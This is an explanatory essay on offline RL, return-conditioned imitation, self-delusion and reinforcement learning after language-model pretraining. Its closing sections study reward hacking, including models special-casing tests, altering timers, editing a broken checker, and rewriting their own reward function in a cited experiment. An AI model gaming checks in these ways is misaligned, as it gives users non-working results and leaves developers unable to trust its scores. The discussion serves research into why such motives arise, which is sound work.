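Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) prove in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that with unlimited data this method finds the best policy under three conditions. Actions must have predictable results, the user must ask for the best achievable return, and some recorded sequences must have achieved it.

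They also work out what happens when results are slightly unpredictable. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest chance that an action has an unusual result, $\alpha$ the share of sequences that reach the target, and $H$ the number of steps, each worth at most one point. The model's average return falls short of the target by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and ten steps, the bound is 1.2 points if a tenth of the sequences reach the target. If only one in a thousand does, the bound is 100 points, which is uninformative because ten steps can't earn more than 10 points.

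Good long sequences can be extremely rare in data from mediocre players. In one example that Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct, learning the right first action requires on the order of $10^{H/2}$ sequences, where $H$ is the number of steps in each sequence. For 20 steps, that is about ten billion sequences.

A related weakness is that the method can't reliably combine parts of different sequences, which researchers call stitching. Suppose one set of travellers always goes from a village to a bridge and then gets lost, while another set starts at the bridge and reaches the city. A method that estimates Q-values learns that the bridge is a good place and sends travellers from the village there. A return-conditioned model's training data contains no journey from the village to the city, so asking it for success won't reliably make it choose the road to the bridge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement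 Learning* (2026) still calls this inability to stitch the method's "central limitation".

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that methods based on Q-values did better than return conditioning on most of the standard datasets they tried. The difference was largest in mazes, where a good route has to be stitched together from parts of several poor ones. Return conditioning did well with 25 good but imperfect human demonstrations of handling a pen. People who write about their work often stop partway or start from someone else's result, so a model of ordinary text would face the stitching problem too.

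### Sequences that succeeded by luck

Even with unlimited data, asking for a high return can select a bad action. Suppose Safe always returns 5, while Risky returns 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0, and people in the data chose each half the time. Only Risky returns 10, so the formula gives it a probability of $0.5 \times 0.1 / 0.05 = 1$ when the target is 10. The model predicts this correctly, but it then always picks Risky and gets 1 on average, although a target of 5 would have given it 5 every time.

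A better target doesn't always exist. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the only returns are success and failure. Suppose the good action succeeds 90% of the time, the bad one succeeds 10% of the time, and people choose the good action only 10% of the time. Successes are then equally likely to come from either action ($0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$), so a model asked for success picks the good action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. Copying everyone would succeed 18% of the time, and always choosing the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

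Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove that a model of this kind can reliably reach a target only if the target carries no information about chance events. "Got 10" fails this condition because it reveals that the gamble succeeded. Their method, ESPER, groups sequences so that knowing a sequence's group doesn't help to predict chance events. It then labels each sequence with its group's average return. In the example, every Risky sequence would get the label 1 and every Safe sequence 5, so asking for the highest label selects Safe.

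ESPER outperformed ordinary return conditioning on three tasks where the best possible average is 1. It scored 1.0 versus −0.02 on a gambling task, 0.99 versus 0.80 on Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and 0.81 versus 0.57 on the puzzle game 2048.

Outcomes in ordinary text involve a lot of luck. A successful investor's memoir pairs a sequence of decisions with an excellent return, and someone who prompts a base model for the decisions of a future billionaire is asking for decisions that led to a high return, even if that return may have depended on luck. Grouping similar sequences of decisions might help if the corpus also included investors who made the same bets and lost, but they are less likely to publish memoirs.

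A forum post called *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes another way to use a model of labelled sequences. A program uses the model to predict the average return after each possible action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. For Safe and Risky the predictions are 5 and 1, so it takes Safe. The post concludes that language models can easily become agents that maximise utility. The combined system would be such an agent, but the program does the maximising and the network only predicts. The system also relies on accurate predictions for the actions it chooses, and these can be wrong if the demonstrators acted on information the model lacks.

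### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The recorded sequences contain only the expert's choice and what was inside, so every box opened in the records holds a prize. A model that has learned these records perfectly opens each box half the time, as the expert did. It then predicts a prize with certainty but gets one only half the time.

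The expert's choice was evidence about where the prize was, because the expert knew. The model's own choice isn't, yet the model makes the same inference from it. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ an action and $o$ the result. Someone watching the expert should update by

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

Someone who chose the action without knowing $\theta$ should leave out the middle factor, $P(a \mid \theta)$. Keeping it is a mistake called self-delusion.

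The mistake can persist even when the model sees the results of its actions. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert usually knows which machine is best, and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model trained to imitate this expert plays machine 3 and gets nothing. The probability it assigns to machine 3 being the best should fall from 20% to 8%, but it rises to 33% because the model treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. In one simulated run, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although machine 1 was the best. When the researchers stopped counting the model's own choices as evidence about which machine was best, the model tried several machines and mostly settled on the right one.

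For a language model, the hidden fact might be something the writers of its training text had looked up. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper. People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model continues as if the guess were correct. Ortega and colleagues suggest that this contributes to the false statements language models make. A commenter on the forum post isn't convinced and wants more evidence. They see self-delusion as an ordinary case of using a model in conditions unlike its training, and compare it to avoiding the doctor because people who don't go tend to be healthy.

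More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help, because the expert never opens the wrong box in any of them. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem shrinks when observations reveal the hidden fact, for example if the record includes the note that told the expert where to look. It disappears if an expert who knows the fact is available during training. In that case, the model acts during training, which raises the probability of what the expert would have done at each point.

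A model can also learn from the results of its own actions. If it opens boxes at random and trains on what it finds, half the new records contain frogs, and it learns to predict a prize half the time. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches. The correct settings for ten switches were always the same, while the other five changed from game to game and were known only to the experts in the training data. After training on the experts' games, the model greatly overestimated the chance that its own attempts would work. Training on its own games corrected most of this error, reducing their measure of it from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still opened the padlock about as often as before (17.1% of the time, up from 16.3%). Its skill came from the experts' games, since a model trained only on random play almost never opened the padlock (0.05%).

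### Planning around other people's mistakes

Douglas and colleagues describe a second problem, which can occur even when the model sees everything that the demonstrators saw. In their example, a player picks a heart or a diamond in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses.

Suppose the training data comes from people who pick at random. One in eight of them plays three diamonds and wins, and one in four starts with a heart and wins. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so a model asked for a win also starts with a heart two thirds of the time. It wins half of those games. When it starts with a diamond, it always plays two more and wins, because every winner who started with a diamond played three. Overall it wins two thirds of its games, though it could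 win all of them by always starting with a diamond. It mostly avoids diamonds because the people in the data who started with one usually went wrong later.

A model of amateur chess would have the same trouble with a sacrifice that wins only if the player follows it up correctly. If amateurs win 30% of games after the sacrifice and 50% after a quiet move, a model asked for a win will favour the quiet move, even if it could play the follow-up. Douglas and colleagues point out that a larger model or more data of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because the predictions are already correct.

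The model can improve by playing and then training on the games it wins, which is a simple form of reinforcement learning. In the card game, each round of this doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to an optimal policy, provided that the number of states and actions is finite and the original model gives every action some chance. This procedure also solves the earlier example in which success was partly luck. There, the model picked the good action half the time after the first request, and training on its own successes raises that to 90% and then to about 99%. It would not help with Safe and Risky if the user kept asking for 10, because the target is wrong.

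They also trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and tested it against an opponent that moved at random. With a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, the model averaged 0.57 when playing first without a target. Asking it to win raised the average to 0.71, and two rounds of training on its own games raised it to 0.83. However, the measured mismatch between the model with and without a request to win did not fall steadily. The theory predicts only that this mismatch eventually vanishes, so the experiment shows that the procedure helps but gives little evidence about why.

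### Training on searches that include mistakes

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested whether flawless sequences make the best training data. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. To make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, for example, the player can add 74 and 24 to get 98, add 36 and 44 to get 80, and subtract 80 from 98.

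"Stream of Search" trained two models of 250 million parameters from scratch on half a million problems. One model's training data contained only a correct, direct solution to each problem. The other's contained searches by 12 simple programs, written out as text and including dead ends and returns to earlier steps. Only 57% of those searches found a solution. The model trained on searches solved 51.3% of new problems, compared with 25.7% for the model trained on direct solutions.

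Solutions without the search have the same defect as the records of the two boxes. A solver can write "74 + 24" as the first step because a search has already shown that it leads to 18. The solution leaves out that search, so the model has to guess the first step and then continues as if the guess were right. The search text shows how to test whether a step works and what to do if it doesn't.

The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of seeing mistakes from the effect of longer sequences. The search model can try many combinations in one answer, and Gandhi and colleagues count the answer as correct if the solution appears anywhere in it. They trained both models for the same number of steps, but searches are longer than solutions, so the search model also learned from more tokens. It averaged about two arithmetic errors per search and did slightly worse than the programs it learned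 from.

Further training the model to produce correct answers raised its accuracy by another 5 or 6 percentage points, depending on the method. The improved models then solved about 36% of a set of training problems that the original searches had failed on, and about 4% of a harder set that none of the 12 programs could solve. This is some evidence that a model that has learned to search can solve problems its demonstrators could not, although it all comes from one game.

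*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) combines the two kinds of data. Its method takes one of the model's failed searches, inserts the next step of the correct solution at the point where the search went wrong, and lets the model continue from there. The resulting sequence reaches the answer but keeps the failed attempts before each correct step.

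### Agent logs in midtraining

The evidence from larger language models comes mainly from developers who add agent logs to midtraining. *daVinci-Dev* reports that logs of real runs were not enough on their own and worked best alongside a far larger set of sequences reconstructed from code changes. Adding the logs to that set raised a 72-billion-parameter model's final score on software tasks from 56.5% to 57.8%. Both versions of the model were also trained on logs in post-training, so the difference measures only the added benefit of including them in midtraining.

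*Youtu-LLM* (2025) compares versions of a small model trained with and without a midtraining stage on agent data, then given the same post-training. The extra stage improved results on most of the agent benchmarks. Before post-training, performance rose by more than 6% over 340 billion tokens, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Part of the gain may come from the additional training itself rather than from the use of agent data.

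How developers use expert logs can matter more than adding them earlier. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) treats a log as a series of decisions, each made in a particular situation. Instead of only copying the expert's actions, the model is trained to prefer them over alternatives in the same situation, especially where it would otherwise go wrong. On a test of tool use, a two-billion-parameter model reached 90.9% accuracy with this method, compared with 57.1% with plain imitation. This result covers one small model on one benchmark, but it suggests that plain imitation leaves much of the information in expert logs unused.

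Developers also have to decide whether the model should learn to predict tool responses. *TrajLong* (2026) describes computing the loss on every token of a log or only on the agent's reasoning and actions.

Most developers filter their logs, but they may keep runs that contain mistakes. In an early set of 859,176 logs, Singhal and colleagues removed only about 1%, mostly unfinished runs. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes keeping only valid and complete runs. An agent can make several mistakes and still finish a run, so logs that pass such filters can still show it noticing and correcting its mistakes.

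*IQuest-Q1* also measures progress by how well the model predicts new logs of competent agents, alongside tests of particular abilities. Prediction is easy to measure, but the two-box example shows why it can't replace the ability tests. The model in that example predicts the expert's records as well as anyone could without knowing where the prize is, yet it still opens the wrong box half the time.

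### What completeness, skill and outcome labels add

We can compare the three properties in one example. Suppose half of all broken boilers need a new igniter and half need a new valve, and a quick meter test shows which. Expert technicians always run the test and replace the right part. Other technicians guess and are right half the time. The table shows how often a perfectly trained model would replace the right part first, depending on which repair records it was trained on. In the mixed records, experts did 30% of the repairs.

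| Technicians | Meter test recorded | Outcome recorded | Right part first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | No | No | 50% |
| Experts | Yes | No | 100% |
| Mixed | Yes | No | 65% |
| Mixed | Yes | Yes, and the user asks for success | 73% |
| Mixed | No | Yes, and the user asks for success | 50% |

The completeness of the records matters most in this example. If the experts' records leave out the test, a model trained on them does no better than guessing. Labelling the records with outcomes doesn't help, because the model can't learn a step it never sees. If the records include the test, training only on experts raises the model's success rate by 35 percentage points over training on a mix of experts and guessers. Adding outcome labels to the mixed records recovers 8 of those points. It doesn't recover more because many of the guessers succeeded by luck. If the model could also train on its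 own successful repairs, it would eventually run the test every time.

Training on experts' records alone is best only if the model carries out each step as well as the experts do. If it misreads the meter one time in ten, it will replace the wrong part in 10% of boilers, and the experts' records include no boilers that stay cold after a repair. The guessers' records do include such cases if they continue until the boiler works, so a model trained on both could learn to replace the other part.

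## What reinforcement learning after pretraining changes

A model trained only to imitate experts gets no feedback on which of its own attempts work. Developers provide this feedback by having the model generate whole responses, scoring them with a reward model or a checking program, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Nearly every model that people use has had some training of this kind. Reward shapes some of the behaviour of these models, so conclusions about base models may not hold for them.

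### The best policy under a penalty

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the base model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the base model's probability for response $y$ to some prompt, $r(y)$ the reward for that response, and $b$ the weight of the penalty. Training then tries to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

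The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the policy's own responses, so we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$-b\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}\right].$$

The products $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$ don't add up to 1. If $Z$ is their sum, dividing by $Z$ gives a proper set of probabilities,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{Z},$$

and the objective becomes $b\log Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy therefore multiplies each base probability by $e^{r/b}$ and rescales. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, start from the same result, with $\beta$ in place of $1/b$.

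Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer to a coding problem 80% of the time and a correct one 19.99% of the time. In the remaining 0.01% of attempts, its output exploits a bug in the scoring program. The reward is 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a correct one and 2 for the exploit.

| Penalty weight $b$ | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 19.99% | 0.01% |
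| 10 | 78.4% | 21.6% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 59.5% | 40.4% | 0.05% |
| 0.2 | 2.4% | 90.8% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.002% | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| 0.05 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | over 99.999% |

When $b$ is large, the model still writes text much like what it learned to predict. When $b$ is very small, the model is close to a plain reward maximiser and nearly always uses the exploit, however rare it was in the base model. At intermediate values, the exploit's low probability in the base model protects the developer, because the reward for correct answers takes effect first.

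Actual training only approximates this optimum, and many developers leave the penalty out. But *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) shows that an idealised version of training without the penalty also produces policies of this form, so stopping early has much the same effect as a large $b$.

Reinforcement learning is similar to next-token prediction when the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, and there is no penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simple path-finding task that each policy-gradient step has the same loss as next-token training on the model's own correct outputs. The advantage over training on a fixed dataset is that the model keeps generating new data, including correct paths absent from the original dataset.

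Reinforcement learning also makes the model's solutions less diverse. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, which the base model writes 15% and 5% of the time. The formula above keeps their ratio at three to one for every $b$. The policy gradient raises this ratio because it reinforces the more common solution more strongly. Wang, Shen and colleagues found that diversity kept falling even after their small transformer solved every training problem. Adding a penalty preserved more diversity but somewhat reduced accuracy.

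### Worse predictions of ordinary text

If the base model matches the text people write, any change to its probabilities makes its predictions of that text worse. In the table above, the policy for $b = 0.2$ would have an average loss on people's answers 2.49 nats higher than the base model's.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, measured this loss of predictive ability by comparing two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The post-trained versions were worse at predicting web pages, scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and news. They were also worse at predicting conversations with assistants, the kind of text closest to their later training. Even after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on the text in question, the post-trained ones predicted it less well. This suggests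 that the ability doesn't simply remain intact but unused in the layers before the final one, though the researchers claim only that recovering it isn't trivial.

The post-trained models were much better at predicting their own text. When continuing it, they gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for base models. The researchers also generated 100 responses to each of 80 short prompts. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60% of a post-trained model's responses to a prompt. The responses contained these shared passages in the same order but differed in the text between them, as if the model were filling in an outline. Base models showed no such structure, even when the researchers adjusted the sampling to make overall variety similar.

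Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that the trade-off may be fundamental, because an agent writing a long answer has to settle roughly what it will write later, while a predictor has to assign probability to every continuation a person might choose. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. A model could in principle do both, predicting a wide range of continuations when given a web page and committing to an outline when given a question. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024, and their training rewarded pleasing answers to people's questions, not solutions to hard problems. The results do show that "a predictor of human text" no longer accurately describes a model after post-training.

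### Rare reasoning becomes common

Pretraining text rarely contains complete records of someone working through a problem, but reinforcement learning can make a rare pattern the model's default. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens on a deliberately simple task. The input is a list of 50 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is their product. Some training texts give the answer immediately, while others first write out the running product after each number.

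The long texts are easy to learn from, since each step is one multiplication. The short ones are practically impossible to learn from, because a network has to find the product of 50 numbers in one step. Suppose a quarter of the texts are long. A well-trained model writes a long, correct answer 25% of the time and a short guess 75% of the time. Half of the guesses are right, so its accuracy is 62.5%.

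If a sampling program always picks the most likely token instead, accuracy falls to 50%. The first token of every long answer repeats the first number in the input, and so do half of the short answers. After that token, the chance that the answer is a long one is $0.25/(0.25 + 0.375) = 0.4$. This is below one half, so the program always stops after one token. If $p$ is the share of long texts, the chance is $2p/(1+p)$, which exceeds one half only when $p$ is above one third. In experiments, transformers had the same threshold.

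When the model then trains on its own correct answers, all the long answers pass the check but only half the short ones do, so the odds of a long answer double with each round. Starting from 25%, the share of long answers rises to 40% after one round, which is enough for the program to pick them. Starting from 1%, the program needs six rounds before it picks long answers. Tsilivis and colleagues found that a model which still guessed after nearly 13 million ordinary training texts reached 100% accuracy soon after they switched to reinforcement learning. Its answers also grew from one token to 50 because long answers were right more often, even though the training didn't reward length itself.

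The same thing happened on harder tasks. Models were trained to multiply five-digit numbers, with the working shown in a quarter of the examples. When the program always picked the most likely token, reinforcement learning took them from almost no correct answers to nearly all correct. With seven-digit numbers and working in only a tenth of the examples, the model did not learn to use the working during pretraining, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify. Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included reasoning. Reinforcement learning quickly brought it up to the level of a model that had seen reasoning in every example. It then kept improving and produced solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data, probably by drawing on its pretraining.

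So a corpus in which complete reasoning is scarce can still produce a model that reasons most of the time. This assumes, as the researchers acknowledge, that the data contains some correct and detailed demonstrations of the task. That is true of school mathematics, but for a task that nobody has written up in full, the model's initial chance of success might be too low for it to succeed in any realistic number of attempts.

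### Values that come from the base model

Pretraining affects the penalised optimum through $\pi_0$ and can also affect it through $r$. Developers usually build a reward model by further training a language model on people's rankings, so the reward model starts with whatever its base model learned.

Christian and colleagues asked ten leading reward models, built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward for every token in the vocabulary. Models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. When one developer trained both kinds on the same preference data, the Llama version gave its highest rewards to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variants of "Love". The token probabilities of the pretrained models showed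 the same split.

The ratio of two models' probabilities also defines an implied reward, which would turn the first model into the second. Christian and colleagues calculated it for every pairing of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, using models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. After they adjusted for tokens that neither model would ever output, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings. We can learn little about a single model from an implied reward, but it is useful here because it describes a difference between two models.

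To find out how long the bias lasts, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and levelled off about a third of the way through. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even then both still differed from models built on Qwen. These tests use one-word answers and mostly cover two broad dimensions of value, so they don't show how an assistant would act in a real dispute between freedom and love. But they are good evidence that training on human rankings adjusts preferences a reward model already has instead of creating them from nothing. A checking program isn't built from a pretrained model, so when it supplies the reward, pretraining affects the optimum only through $\pi_0$.

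### New abilities or better odds

Reinforcement learning clearly makes models solve more problems on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets them solve problems that the base model never could. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts therefore has a pass@256 of 92%.

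Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

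Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' late successes, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of 25 school mathematics questions that the base model rarely got right, 24 had at least one properly reasoned solution. The base model also gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. In contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve.

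*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. The base model solved, within 64 attempts, all 29 problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that several methods with no information about correctness, including sharper sampling and even spurious rewards, reproduce much of the gain. This fits with the chess models described earlier, which played better when the sampling program favoured likelier moves.

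It is less clear how much the trained models lose. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, re-examined nine public models, including four of those behind the original claim. Only one narrowly met his statistical criterion for a real reversal, and none did after he corrected for the number of tests. Part of the problem is that base models ramble, and a solution cut off by the token limit counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts, against 12.2% for its trained version. When Yang raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 fresh competition problems, two small trained models fell behind their base model, with the crossover somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, but two models with seven billion parameters did not.

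The remaining losses came from a few problems. On average, training helped with hard problems, but 2–3% of the problems the base model could solve became practically unsolvable because the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. For example, the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other.

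The penalised optimum doesn't predict this. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/b}$ on every problem, so the odds on those two problems should have improved by the same factor. But a network doesn't learn each problem separately. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* models this by assuming that problems share strategies. Suppose strategy A solves 90% of problems, strategy B solves the other 10%, and the base model uses each half the time. If training can only reweight strategies by their average reward, with $b = 0.2$, B's share falls to 1.8% and the chance of success on the first attempt rises from 50% to 89%. With four attempts, the base model's chance of success is 94% and the trained model's is 91%, because the base model still uses B often enough to solve most of the problems that need it.

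Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning does create abilities, by combining skills that the model already has. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to train models to recall stored facts and to use new facts in a prompt. Reinforcement learning then enabled the models to combine the two skills, but only if they had already mastered each one. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model two functions, $f$ and $g$, without showing it any examples of $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning helped the model learn to combine them.

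The results aren't consistent, however. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but did not help a model that had seen no two-part examples, even though it could do each part. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately mostly failed on problems that needed both. Difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), success within 128 attempts improved when reinforcement learning used tasks slightly harder than those in pretraining, but not when the tasks were already easy or much too hard.

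The two sides also disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving single steps can make whole new solutions possible. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, so 1,000 samples will almost certainly include no success. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. This is amplification, because the base model could already do every step, but anyone who wants the task done would call it a new ability. Public experiments mostly involve small models, short training runs and single answers, which is where we would expect amplification to look least impressive.

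### Whether reward becomes the goal

All of this concerns what a model can do, which is a separate question from whether training makes it pursue reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the best-known argument that reinforcement learning usually doesn't have this effect.

Turner begins with a test for a reward optimiser, his term for what we have called a reward-seeker. If such an agent can either complete the task without reward or get the reward without completing the task, it reliably chooses the reward. Suppose a coding agent can either fix a bug, knowing that a broken checker will record a failure, or leave the bug and edit the checker to record a success. A reward-seeker edits the checker, while an agent that cares about working code fixes the bug.

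His argument rests on how training works. In the policy gradient methods that developers use for language models, reward determines how strongly an update reinforces what the system just did. Suppose a robot gets a reward when it puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens the computations its network was just running, which deal with rubbish, bins and arm movements. It tends to strengthen thoughts about reward only if the robot was already having them and acting on them. If the robot later learns that pressing a button delivers reward, it has no particular reason to press it, because training has only given it reasons to pick up rubbish. A robot that cares about rubbish might even avoid the button, since pressing it would retrain the robot to care about something else.

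Turner argues that even if training selects the systems that get the most reward, those systems need not seek reward. The same reasoning would predict that people want to maximise copies of their DNA, because evolution selected them for passing on their genes. Few people want that, and most want food, company and children. Training also selects equally strongly for everything that coincides with reward. If a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things to the same degree.

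Another objection relies on theorems that some reinforcement learning methods converge on the policy with the highest reward. Those theorems assume that the system tries every action in every situation. No real system does, so it may never try the actions that would earn the most reward.

Turner doesn't rule out reward-seekers. He expects capable systems to care about reward to some extent, much as people care about pleasure, but not as their main motive. He limits the argument to policy gradient methods without an explicit model of the world, and notes that he had not analysed systems that start as pretrained language models.

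That last gap matters a great deal for language models. The robot in his example learned about rubbish long before it learned about reward. By the time reinforcement learning starts, a language model has been trained on textbooks on the subject, stories about machines that hack their own rewards, and discussions of how developers train models like it. It can have thoughts about reward from the start, and if acting on them earns reward, training can strengthen them. Pretraining removes one of the better reasons for thinking that the model could not become a reward-seeker, though it doesn't make the model one.

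### Habits and plans

Critics also question whether the argument holds even when limited to policy gradient methods, because a simple training method can produce a system that plans. When it has to act, a system that plans predicts what each option would lead to and picks the best, whereas a system acting from habit gives the response it has learned for that situation.

Training with reward can produce a network that doesn't pursue reward. Suppose the left of two levers pays out 75% of the time and the right one 25%. A small network whose only input is the levers learns to pull the left one. If someone swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left until further training gradually changes its habit.

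A developer could also use the same method to train a network on thousands of games when the network has a memory and receives a record of its recent payouts. Between games, there is a 1% chance that the levers swap. Each failure triples the odds that the chosen lever is now the bad one. After four failures in a row, the odds of a swap are 81 to 99, and after five they are 243 to 99. The best policy is therefore to change levers after the fifth failure, and training can teach the network to do this without further changes to its parameters. The network then changes levers in response to its payouts. The same kind of algorithm was used in both cases, so we can't tell from the algorithm alone whether reward will be the target.

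Some game-playing programs are built to search ahead, score the positions they could reach and move towards the best one. If the scores are estimates of future reward, these programs optimise reward, or at least their own prediction of it. A language model has no such search built in, but it can write out its options, estimate how each would turn out and choose one. The more it reasons before acting, the less its behaviour depends on habits that reward reinforced directly.

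A system that plans may still not be planning to get reward. People plan constantly, and they mostly aim at things such as their children's health, not at the pleasure those things produce. A planner needs some standard for comparing outcomes, and training might teach it "tests pass", "the user is satisfied" or "I get a high score". Whether a system acts from habit or from a plan matters mainly when circumstances change. A system with a habit of editing faulty tests will do it in situations that resemble its training, while one that plans for a high score will look for whatever works in the new situation, including methods that training never reinforced.

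### What reward hacking shows

Post-trained models sometimes get high scores in ways their developers did not intend. They write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, or they change a timer so that a slow program appears fast. Researchers call this reward hacking, and many people thought it refuted Turner's argument.

Defenders of Turner's argument reply that "reward hacking" covers two different things. In nearly all observed cases, the model finds an unintended solution to the task as specified, which could come from a habit or from a goal such as "make the tests pass". Turner claimed that models would not come to pursue the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the program that computes it. Anthropic researchers trained a model on milder kinds of gaming, then gave it repeated opportunities to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in well under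 1% of trials.

Trying to pass tests is different from seeking reward, but the distinction is less reassuring for developers than it may seem, because a model that pursues passing tests at the expense of working software is already not doing what its user wanted. Some researchers hold an intermediate view, that recent reasoning models want, in a weak sense, to do whatever counts as solving the task, at least when writing code. This goal is closer to reward than to the user's intentions, and it sometimes leads to methods that training never reinforced. A model with this goal might still leave the reward signal alone even if it could alter it.

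The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose it writes that a grader will probably check only the output file, and then neglects everything else. It may be aiming for a high grade, it may be treating the grader's rules as the best available evidence of what the user wants, or it may have learned that this kind of reasoning tends to come before successful answers. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to tell the model, truthfully, that the grader will reward one thing and the user wants another, as in Turner's test. Even then, a model that expects to be tested might choose the user's option to get a better grade.

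### Which motivations training favours

We can make the selection argument more precise by treating motivations like the long and short answers in the multiplication task. Suppose a model aims to pass the tests by any means in 1% of its attempts, perhaps because it is continuing a story about that kind of AI, and aims to do what the user asked in the rest. Both kinds of attempt pass 60% of the time when the tests are sound. One task in ten has a faulty test, which the first kind of attempt always passes and the second still passes 60% of the time. Overall, the first kind passes 64% of the time and the second 60%.

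If the model trains on its successes, the odds of aiming to pass by any means grow by a factor of $0.64/0.60$, or about 7%, in each round. It would take about 71 rounds for this aim to appear in half of all attempts. If only one task in a hundred had a faulty test, it would take about 690 rounds. If every test were sound, this aim's share would stay at 1% however long training went on, because the two aims would earn the same reward.

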